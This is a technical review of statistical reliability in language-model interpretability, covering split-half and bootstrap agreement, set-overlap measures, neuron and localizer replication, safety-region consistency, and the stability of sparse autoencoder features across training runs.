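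Comparisons between prompt sets can also be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of that rise would occur without the treatment, because low first readings are partly due to chance. By the same reasoning, heads that rank highest on the original prompts will tend to lose importance on paraphrases, even if the wording makes no difference to the model.

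Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to those claims. A strict statistical threshold does not prevent this distortion. In their simulations of a region that was equally active in two conditions, a circular analysis with strict selection produced a false difference in 20 of 100 runs, when about five were expected.

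*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, collects answers from five researchers with differing views to the same questions about how much this matters. Edward Vul held that circular effect sizes are meaningless for inference because nobody knows how inflated they are. Thomas Nichols agreed that they are biased but considered false positives from circularity rare, and noted that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows. Both points apply to networks. Selection hardly inflates the score of a head that scores far above the rest, like the main Name Movers, but it can account for much of the score of a head that barely passed the cut-off.

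The five also differed on what makes two data sets independent. In a study of a group, Nichols counted data sets as independent only if they came from different people, since two runs from one person share that person's peculiarities. Vul thought new runs from the same people were enough for some claims, such as one about a brain region that researchers locate separately in each person. A template is much like a person here, and the prompts made from it are like that person's runs.

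### NPAIRS and the two uses of a split

A split can test whether both halves give the same result and whether the result from one half works on the other. *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments* (2002) introduced NPAIRS (nonparametric prediction, activation, influence and reproducibility resampling), a brain-imaging framework that combines both tests.

In *Optimizing the fMRI data-processing pipeline using prediction and reproducibility performance metrics*, Strother, La Conte and colleagues (2004) applied split-half resampling to scans of 16 volunteers who alternated between resting and pressing a sensor at one of five force levels. They randomly divided the volunteers into two groups of eight, 50 times over. For each split, they fitted a statistical model to each group and measured reproducibility as the correlation between the two resulting brain maps. They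 then used each group's model to predict which condition each scan in the other group came from.

Reproducibility was highest when the model used 50 to 100 summary variables, but prediction was best with 200. This choice changed the map of the brain's response to the level of force. Activity in the primary motor area was much stronger at the setting that predicted best, and was missing from some slices at the setting that reproduced best. Reproducibility also failed to separate the effect of interest from slow trends during a scan, because those trends recurred just as dependably in both groups. To speed up the analysis, the team had compressed all the volunteers' scans together before splitting them, so even this study did not keep its halves completely separate.

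For a circuit, reproducibility is how well the circuits from the two halves agree, and the counterpart of prediction is how faithful one half's circuit is on the other half's prompts. Neither measure can replace the other. The Gemma-3-12B circuits for open-ended grading, for example, were stable but had almost no faithfulness. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) similarly found that, for models trained on tabular data, the accuracy of a model's predictions had no association with the stability of its list of important variables.

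Testing whether stable circuits are also more faithful requires splitting the prompts into more than two parts, because an unusual prompt that affects both measures would create a correlation between them. To avoid this, Raju divided the mouse data into four parts, estimating reliability on two and decoding accuracy on the other two.

### Agreement between scores and between sets

If the claim is about the scores of all components, the natural measure is a rank correlation, which limits the influence of a few extreme components. The Spearman–Brown formula is derived for the Pearson correlation, so applying it to a rank correlation gives an approximation.

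If the claim is a circuit or another selected set, the usual measure is the Jaccard index. When two sets each have k members and share s of them, together they contain 2k − s different members, so

J = s / (2k − s)

Solving for the shared fraction gives s/k = 2J / (1 + J), which converts one description of the overlap into another. The equation coincidentally has the same form as the Spearman–Brown formula for two halves, but it can't be used to predict anything about a longer prompt set.

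| Jaccard index | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each set in common | 18% | 50% | 67% | 89% | 95% |

A Jaccard index of 0.50 therefore sounds worse than it is, since two thirds of each circuit appears in the other.

Even two sets of k members drawn at random from the same E candidates would share k²/E members on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about k/(2E − k). *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so two random circuits of 200 edges would have an index of about 0.003. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would have an index of about 0.10.

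Beating chance is easy when the baseline is this low. Mahale varied the settings of the analysis and found an average overlap 45 times the chance level, but remarked that this is not evidence of much. The average overlap was 0.14, which means that three quarters of each circuit is absent from the other.

The baseline also depends on the level of detail. *Judge Circuits* compared circuits by their edges and by the heads and feed-forward parts that the edges connect, and generally found more agreement in the second, coarser comparison. Some increase is expected by chance. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and feed-forward parts, so if two circuits each touch 80 of them at random, their index will be about 0.34.

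A chance-corrected measure makes results with different baselines easier to compare. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes the Jaccard measure and an index by Ludmila Kuncheva as the two most widely accepted. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, started from the size of the overlap and corrected it for chance:

K = (sE − k²) / (k(E − k))

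K is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. If two sets of 26 heads share 13, and two sets of 200 edges share 100, J is 0.33 in both cases. But K is 0.39 for the heads and 0.50 for the edges, because a larger share of the heads' overlap is expected by chance.

Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, listed the properties a stability measure should have and found that the ordinary correlation coefficient has all of them. Each half gives a column with 1 for each selected component and 0 for each of the others, and the measure is the correlation between the two columns. It equals K when the halves select the same number of components, and it also works when the numbers differ.

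If one half selects a backup head and the other half selects a different head that does the same job, all of these measures count it as plain disagreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures that give credit for similar members. Across all 16,384 possible pairs of sets drawn from seven candidates, their scores differed strongly from those of the unadjusted measure. The adjusted measures require a table of which components count as similar. The researcher should settle this table before seeing the halves, because otherwise almost any disagreement can be explained away.

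### What a cut-off does to similar scores

Two halves with very similar head scores can produce quite different circuits once heads are selected. In this invented example, no head's score differs by more than 0.02 between the halves.

| Head | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Second half | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

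Between the two halves, the heads' scores correlate at 0.998 and their ranks at 0.81. But a circuit of the top four heads contains A, B, C and D on the first half and A, B, E and F on the second, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. The index is low because the cutoff falls among four heads (C, D, E and F) with nearly equal scores. A circuit of the top two or the top six heads would have been identical in both halves, so a researcher can show the effect of the cutoff by reporting the overlap at several sizes.

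The example also shows why the Spearman–Brown formula does not apply to Jaccard values. The formula is derived from how true variance and error variance add up as a test gets longer, and a Jaccard index is not a ratio of variances. Suppose heads C to F have exactly the same true importance. Each half then yields two of the four at random, and the index averages 0.62 whether the halves contain a hundred prompts or a million. The formula would wrongly predict that the index approaches 1 as prompts are added. But if the gap in importance at the cut-off is wide, the index can reach 1 with very few prompts. It is better to measure the overlap with, say, 25, 50 and 100 prompts in each half and see whether it is still rising.

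### Split halves and the bootstrap

Circuit researchers who test stability often use the bootstrap instead of splitting the prompts in half. Méloux and colleagues sampled their original prompts with replacement to make 100 new data sets, so some prompts appeared several times in a data set and others not at all. They reran the whole discovery procedure on each data set and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of the resulting circuits.

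Bootstrap agreement is higher than split-half agreement for the same scores because any two bootstrap replicates share many prompts. A short derivation gives the size of the difference. Let T be the variance of the true scores across components, and let E be the variance of the error in a component's average over the full prompt set, with errors independent across prompts and components. The reliability of the full set is R = T / (T + E).

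A bootstrap replicate takes its prompts from the full set, so its scores scatter around the full-set averages, errors included. The resampling adds a new error with a variance of about E, because drawing n prompts from the set scatters an average about as much as drawing n prompts from the population did. Each replicate's scores therefore have a variance of T + 2E. Two replicates share the full-set averages, so their covariance is T + E, and

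correlation of two replicates = (T + E) / (T + 2E) = 1 / (2 − R)

where the last step divides top and bottom by T + E. The scores from half the prompts also have a variance of T + 2E, since halving the number of prompts doubles the error variance. But two separate halves share only the true scores:

correlation of two halves = T / (T + 2E) = R / (2 − R)

| Reliability of the full set | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
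|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves, uncorrected | 0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Two bootstrap replicates | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Pure noise gives a correlation of about 0.5 under the bootstrap and about 0 under split halves. If the errors are independent, a researcher can recover the reliability from a bootstrap correlation b as 2 − 1/b.

No such conversion exists for selected sets, but bootstrapping inflates their agreement too. If the errors follow a bell curve and every true score is zero, the sets of the 200 highest-scoring edges out of 32,491 in two bootstrap replicates will have a Jaccard index of about 0.06. That is about 18 times the chance value for separate samples, so the usual chance formula is the wrong comparison for bootstrap results. Low agreement between replicates is strong evidence of instability because it occurs despite the shared prompts, but high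 agreement is much weaker evidence of stability than the same figure from split halves.

The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. One hundred replicates form 4,950 pairs, but each replicate appears in 99 of them. Mahale had the same problem when comparing thousands of circuits in pairs, and calculated the uncertainty by resampling the analyses rather than the pairs.

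Near-duplicates are a problem for the bootstrap too. Resampling individual prompts does not show how a finding would vary with new templates, so the researcher has to resample whole templates to measure that. Drawing a bootstrap sample first and then splitting it is also a mistake, because copies of the same prompt will land in both halves.

Split halves err in the opposite direction, because each half contains only half the data. Without a length correction for circuits, the error can be large. In *Judge Circuits*, one model's circuits for rating reviews overlapped by 22% when the researchers split 145 prompt pairs and by 46.5% when they split 500. A low overlap between small halves may therefore reflect their size more than the reliability of the circuit from the full set.

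For correlations, the reliability of the full prompt set always lies between the uncorrected split-half figure and the bootstrap figure. The same should hold roughly for Jaccard values, though no formula guarantees it. Reporting both figures therefore gives readers a plausible range for the overlap they could expect from a new prompt set of the same size.

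## Neurons and attention heads

### A neuron whose label depended on the text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about single neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They picked a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, and looked up the sentences on which the neuron's value was highest in three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked what a particular song means. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, they began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

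Splitting the Quora questions in half would almost certainly not have revealed the problem. Both halves would have contained plenty of questions about songs, so a researcher would have reached the same wrong label twice. The disagreement appears only when the text is split by source, with all the text from each source kept together.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-activating or drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four bodies of text, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions in BERT's activations, which don't correspond to any neuron. A clear theme in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has its own function.

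Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to geometry. BERT represents similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Sentences from different sources also occupy different regions, so the farthest ten from Quora have little in common with the farthest ten from Wikipedia. Pooling the sources would often not have helped, because in 62% of the comparisons between two sources, the neuron's ten highest values in one were all higher than its ten highest in the other. A pooled top ten would then have come entirely from one source.

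Some meanings carried over between the novels and the Wikipedia sentences. A word became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction for 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia sentences. The trend ran the same way in both sources for 5.9% of pairs, about twice the 3.1% expected if the trends in the two sources were unrelated.

### A split-half test of attention heads

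The most direct use of split halves on attention heads is in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*. At each token, a head builds its output by mixing vectors from that token and earlier ones, called value vectors. A recent proposal for redesigning transformers deletes the part of the output that points in the same direction as the token's own value vector. If y is the head's output and v is that value vector scaled to length 1, the edited output is

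z = y − (y · v)v

The study computed a structural statistic and an effect for each head. The structural statistic is the average cosine between the head's output and the token's own value vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect is the change in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from applying the edit to that head alone. If the statistic predicted the effect, researchers could find the heads that matter for this edit without intervening on any of them.

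The study measured both numbers in three models, GPT-2 and two from the open Pythia family, on two halves of a text collection, with 64 documents of 128 tokens in each half. It then computed rank correlations between the halves across heads. An appendix adds two larger Pythia models, with 32 documents per half. The last two columns below apply the Spearman–Brown formula, which the study did not use and which is only approximate for rank correlations.

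| Model | Documents per half | Statistic: correlation between halves | Effect: correlation between halves | Effect: reliability of both halves together | Documents needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 150 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.994 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 800 |
| Pythia-410M | 64 | 0.991 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 510 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32 | 0.982 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 145 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.967 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 170 |

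GPT-2's unrounded correlation, for example, is 0.795. A reliability of 0.90 therefore requires 0.90 × 0.205 / (0.795 × 0.10) = 2.3 times as many documents as the 64 in one half, or about 150.

The correction also makes the five models comparable. The first three models have 64 documents in each half and the other two have 32, so the correction estimates the reliability of the last two at 64 documents. With 64 documents each, the reliabilities are 0.80, 0.42, 0.53, 0.80 and 0.77. The two larger Pythia models are thus much easier to measure than the two smaller ones, although the study does not claim a trend with size. Pythia-160M's reliability of 0.42 is below the study's proposed minimum of 0.6 for a reliable effect, and more than half of the variation in its measured effects would be error.

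The statistic and the effect were measured on the same documents, so a prompt set can be large enough for one measurement and far too small for another. The statistic's near-perfect reliability also doesn't establish what it measures. When the study compared each head's output with the value vector of a random earlier token instead of the token's own, the average cosine was still 48% to 63% as large, depending on the model. Much of the alignment is therefore not specific to the token.

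### What a weak correlation can mean

In Pythia-160M, the correlation between the statistic and the effect across heads is only 0.15. Either the statistic is a poor predictor of which heads matter, or errors in the measured effects make a stronger relationship look weak.

To correct for attenuation, the study divides the correlation of 0.15 by √(0.42 × 0.99), or 0.65, and gets 0.23. It calls this a diagnostic, not an estimate, because the 0.15 comes from scores averaged over both halves while the reliabilities describe one half. Using the reliabilities of both halves together gives a divisor of √(0.59 × 0.997) = 0.77 and an estimate of 0.19. Noise therefore lowers the observed correlation, but the true correlation is probably not strong. If the reliability of the effect had been 0.10, an observed correlation of 0.15 would have been compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5.

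The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from a sample of 144 heads. If the heads were independent, a 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.02 to 0.40. Heads interact, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

In the other models, measurement error is a less plausible explanation. The observed correlation is 0.46 in GPT-2, −0.03 in Pythia-410M and 0.003 in Pythia-2.8B. Dividing the two Pythia values by 0.8 or 0.9 leaves them near zero, so the statistic probably doesn't predict the effect in those models, at least on text of this kind.

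Subtracting the alignment with earlier tokens gives a second statistic. In Pythia-160M, its correlation with the effect was 0.19, down from 0.49 in an earlier run. Several details of the procedure changed between the runs, including document length, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### Localizers from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use a localizer to find the brain regions that support an ability. It compares two closely matched tasks, only one of which requires the ability. To find language regions, they scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then keep the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2025. They looked for the units, each a single number in a layer's output, that best separated sentences from lists of made-up words. Removing those units reduced performance on language tasks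 more than removing the same number of other units.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025) applied the method to grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The study used 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, such as "these cats sleep" and "these cats sleeps". For each phenomenon, it split the pairs in half and used each half to select the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, 1% is 768 units.

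The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.46 to 0.91. Random sets would share 1%. As a control, the team took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them ungrammatical, and repeated the procedure. The overlap was 1.03%, so the selection method does not produce agreement when the labels are meaningless.

A program generated the sentences for each phenomenon from a common pattern, so this overlap mainly measures whether the same units turn up on new sentences with that pattern. The units also overlapped significantly with those found on sentences from other collections, for the two kinds of grammar the team could check this way.

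The team selected units using half of the sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and tested whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence in each remaining pair a higher probability. Accuracy fell on average, as predicted. The drop was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1% of units. It varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Google's Gemma-3-4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Phenomena whose selected units overlapped more between halves did not show significantly larger drops.

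Kryvosheieva and colleagues also concluded that different kinds of grammatical agreement share units. The units for two kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun, overlapped by 15% to 23%, while the units for agreement and other grammar overlapped by 6% to 8%. But when they replaced nouns or verbs with other words, which changed the meaning and left the grammar intact, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. This is closer to the overlap between kinds of agreement than to the overlap between agreement and other grammar, so the shared units may not be specific to agreement.

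### Localizers for theory of mind

Results are less favourable for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on ten stories about a false belief with activity on ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds involve false information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. For mathematics, the paper compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. It tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images.

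Removing the top 1% of units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units reduced accuracy the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the mathematics units reduced accuracy more than removing the theory-of-mind units.

The study did not report whether other stories would have selected the same units. Twenty stories is a small sample for ranking many thousands of units, and a rule that takes the top 1% selects just as many units from pure noise. The localizer may have failed because these models have no such units, or because there were too few stories to find them. Comparing the units selected by two halves of the stories would have helped distinguish these explanations.

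Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used far more material. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 stories and questions modelled on those from brain-imaging experiments, covering false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral responsibility. They combined these in different ways to make eight localizers, which they applied to 20 models. To check each localizer, they ran ten tests, each time selecting units on 90% of its items and testing whether those units still responded differently to the two conditions on the remaining 10%. The units passed at least eight of the ten tests for all five localizers that pooled the conditions, and between five and seven for the stricter ones, which required a difference in every pairing of conditions.

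This check avoids circularity, but it is weaker than comparing two selected sets of units. It shows that the chosen units keep responding, but doesn't test whether new items would lead to the same choice.

Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the least active units did, with no clear loss on general language tests. Considered separately, only the localizers based on false beliefs and economic games selected units whose removal clearly did more damage than the control. The localizer based on moral responsibility had passed at least nine of its ten recurrence tests, yet removing its units did no more damage than removing the least active ones. Its units respond reliably to the stories, but there is little evidence that they contribute to the model's reasoning about minds.

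More material may explain why Tsvilodub and colleagues found an effect and Jamaa and colleagues did not, but the studies also differ in other ways. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the models write out a choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues also excluded tasks on which a model performed no better than chance, where accuracy has little room to fall.

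### Safety regions from different datasets

Some researchers look for the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests. If a small set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were responsible, developers could preserve the refusals by freezing those weights before training the model further on new data. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four published methods find the same "safety region" when the harmful requests change.

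They ran each method on ten datasets to get ten regions, and measured overlap as the number of weights or neurons in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. Then they removed from each region whatever the method also marked as important for harmless requests, and measured overlap again. They could not reproduce the second stage of one method, which looks for whole layers. The ranges for the others cover several models and, for the first two methods, several cut-offs.

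| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights that affect the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights that affect a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons active on every harmful request | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small module added for safety training | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

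Overlap across ten sets is a stricter measure than the usual Jaccard index for two, because a weight included in nine regions but missing from the tenth counts as a disagreement. If ten regions of equal size have an overlap of 0.29, anywhere from 31% to 80% of each region could be common to all ten. The share is 80% if each remaining weight appears in only one region. Most of these figures are far above chance and don't rule out a sizeable stable core. NLSR's result of 0.01 for a Mistral model does rule one out, because at most 9% of each region could be common to all ten.

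The drop after removal is harder to explain if the model has a safety region. It means the parts shared by all ten regions are disproportionately ones the model also uses for harmless requests. Li and colleagues suggest that a model must understand a request before it can refuse it, so a method for finding the parts involved in refusal will also find parts used for general comprehension.

Li and colleagues tested SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B by adding ten datasets one at a time. Nine were samples from one source, and the tenth came from another. When they added the dataset from the other source first, the final dataset lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, and the regions seemed to be converging. When they reversed the order and added it last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%. A researcher with only the nine similar datasets would have concluded that the region had nearly converged.

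Li and colleagues present this as a test of the methods' consistency and don't dispute that changing the selected weights can change a model's behavior. Two of the original papers reported that freezing these weights preserved safety during further training, and another found that it did not.

### When the selection method decides the answer

Even if a method selects the same neurons across prompts, another reasonable method might select different ones. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined this in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, using 44 matched sentences in each language. They then removed the top-ranked neurons and measured how much worse the model predicted new sentences in both languages.

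Wu and colleagues mainly ranked neurons by multiplying each neuron's activity by the sensitivity of the loss to that activity. By this measure, removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, while removing English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They then ranked neurons by how much more active they were in one language than in the other, and repeated the test on nine models. With this ranking, Chinese and English neurons were each selective in seven of the nine. Wu and colleagues describe the asymmetry as reversed, but by these counts it disappears.

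The two rankings measure different things, because a neuron can be very active on English text without contributing much to predicting it. Splitting the sentences in half could not reveal the conflict between the rankings, since each might be identical in both halves.

Neurons that respond to numbers gave a similar result. Some become steadily more or less active as the number rises, while others are "peaked": they respond most to numbers around a particular value, as certain neurons in animal brains do. When Wu and colleagues selected neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found no peaked neurons among the top ones, because a straight line fits a peaked response badly. With a criterion that allowed for curves, peaked neurons appeared in every model, and in some models they made up around 40% of the top 30.

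The audit also measured how much selection inflates a neuron's apparent specialization. For neurons selective for a concept such as Paris, it used d′, the gap between a neuron's average activity with and without the concept, in standard deviations. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the sentences used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, d′ on new sentences was lower than it was for made-up concepts. Forcing the most selective neurons to stay active degraded the model's text without making it write about the concept.

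One finding that held up in all 17 models was that a linear formula could predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activity at its name, even for cities not used to fit the formula. It accounted for between 43% and 68% of the variation. Wu and colleagues note that this analysis involves no selection of single neurons and no intervention, so those choices cannot distort the result.

### Neurons that recur in other training runs

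The tests so far keep the model fixed, so they don't show whether training it again would produce the same neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and found the most correlated neuron in each of the other models. From that correlation they subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's activity, which shows how much resemblance would arise without matching neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was more than 0.5.

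In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Many of these neurons had clear interpretations. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma.

With 100 million tokens, the choice of text adds very little error to these correlations, at least for text of the same kind. The low shares therefore reflect real differences between the trained models, and more data would not raise them much. A label for one of the other 98.7% of neurons in GPT-2 medium can still be accurate and highly reliable across prompts, but a researcher shouldn't expect to find the same neuron after retraining. The retrained network may still represent the same information as a direction spread over many neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss.

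The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on five copies of GPT-2 small with 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage of training were still universal at the next. Removing universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than removing non-universal ones.

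Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for matching neurons across families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They count two neurons as a match, and call them Rosetta neurons, if each is the other's closest counterpart. This criterion sets no minimum correlation, so the shares of matching neurons are not comparable with the figures for GPT-2.

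The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons is about 60% lower. Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while other neurons did not.

Dravid and colleagues tested one of these neurons on text from a different source. They had found it in Pythia-6.9B using a general collection of text, where it responded to JavaScript code. They used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means selecting every JavaScript function and nothing else. A non-Rosetta neuron that had also responded to JavaScript in the general text scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. In the new collection, this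 second neuron responded to web programming more broadly.

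## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the network itself, but a sparse autoencoder's features come from a second round of training. That training starts from random weights and can produce a different dictionary each time. If someone retrains the autoencoder on the same network, a finding about a feature may fail to recur because the feature is missing from the new dictionary. Even with a fixed dictionary, the finding may fail to recur because the feature responds differently to new prompts.

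A feature can be consistent across prompts but not across training runs, or the reverse. For example, one feature might be active on every French sentence but appear in only one training run out of ten, while another might appear in every run but become inactive when someone rewords a prompt. Splitting the prompts in half doesn't test whether a feature appears in other runs, because both halves go through the same dictionary.

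### Matching features from two training runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to work out which feature in one run corresponds to which in another. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (d · d′) / (|d| × |d′|)

A common cut-off for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46°. Chance matches are not a concern at that level. GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers, and for any given direction in that space, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

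Researchers also need a rule for pairing features. Suppose features P and Q from one run have these similarities to R and S from another.

| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour pairs both P and Q with R. A one-to-one rule allows each feature only one partner. Pairing the most similar features first would join P to R and leave Q with S, so only one pair would pass the cut-off. The Hungarian algorithm maximises total similarity, so it pairs P with S and Q with R, and both pairs pass.

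Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this algorithm on Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their random initial weights. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is the d in the sum that rebuilds the activations, and an encoder direction, which determines how active the feature is on a given token. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by either direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two runs shared 42% of their features, and nearest-neighbour matching gave about the same figure. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

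They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. About 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ widely in how likely they are to recur, and a single percentage for the whole dictionary does not show this variation.

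The overlap also depended on how the autoencoder keeps most features inactive. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K highest-scoring features at each token and sets the rest to zero. Others add a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with the penalty than with TopK. Earlier studies that reported over 90% overlap in GPT-2 used the penalty and smaller dictionaries. Among TopK autoencoders, overlap fell as the dictionary or K grew and rose with longer training.

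Features without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One run contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The algorithm paired it, at a similarity of 0.10, with a feature from the other run that responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the other autoencoder would have found no feature for those citations, or at least none with a similar direction.

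Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Matches between those autoencoders may partly reflect the shared seed, so anyone comparing published autoencoders should check their seeds first.

### How often each feature reappears

With enough training runs, researchers can estimate a separate probability for each feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and K set to 64. They took the features of one run and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7:

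p = runs with a match / 95

They called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if p was at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

The average p was about 0.75, which is also the share of features one should expect to find in any other single run. That is much higher than the 42% for Pythia-160M, but the two studies used different models and parts of the network, so neither figure describes autoencoders in general. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and required agreement only between decoder directions.

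Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of removing stable or unstable features from the autoencoder's reconstruction. Stable features were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one, which deleted about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the accuracy of the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the model's own activity.

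The unstable features mostly responded to spelling and other surface patterns, such as words that start with "Div". Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics. However, the damage test is an average over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on one token in a million could determine the model's output on that token and barely change the average.

With longer training, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even when the team trained on 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made more difference than the length of training. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activity that the autoencoder reproduces.

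| Type | How it limits active features | Active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalty on total strength | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU | Penalty on total strength | 91 | 0.86 | 0.6% | 76% |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | Keeps the K highest scores | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | Keeps the K highest scores | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

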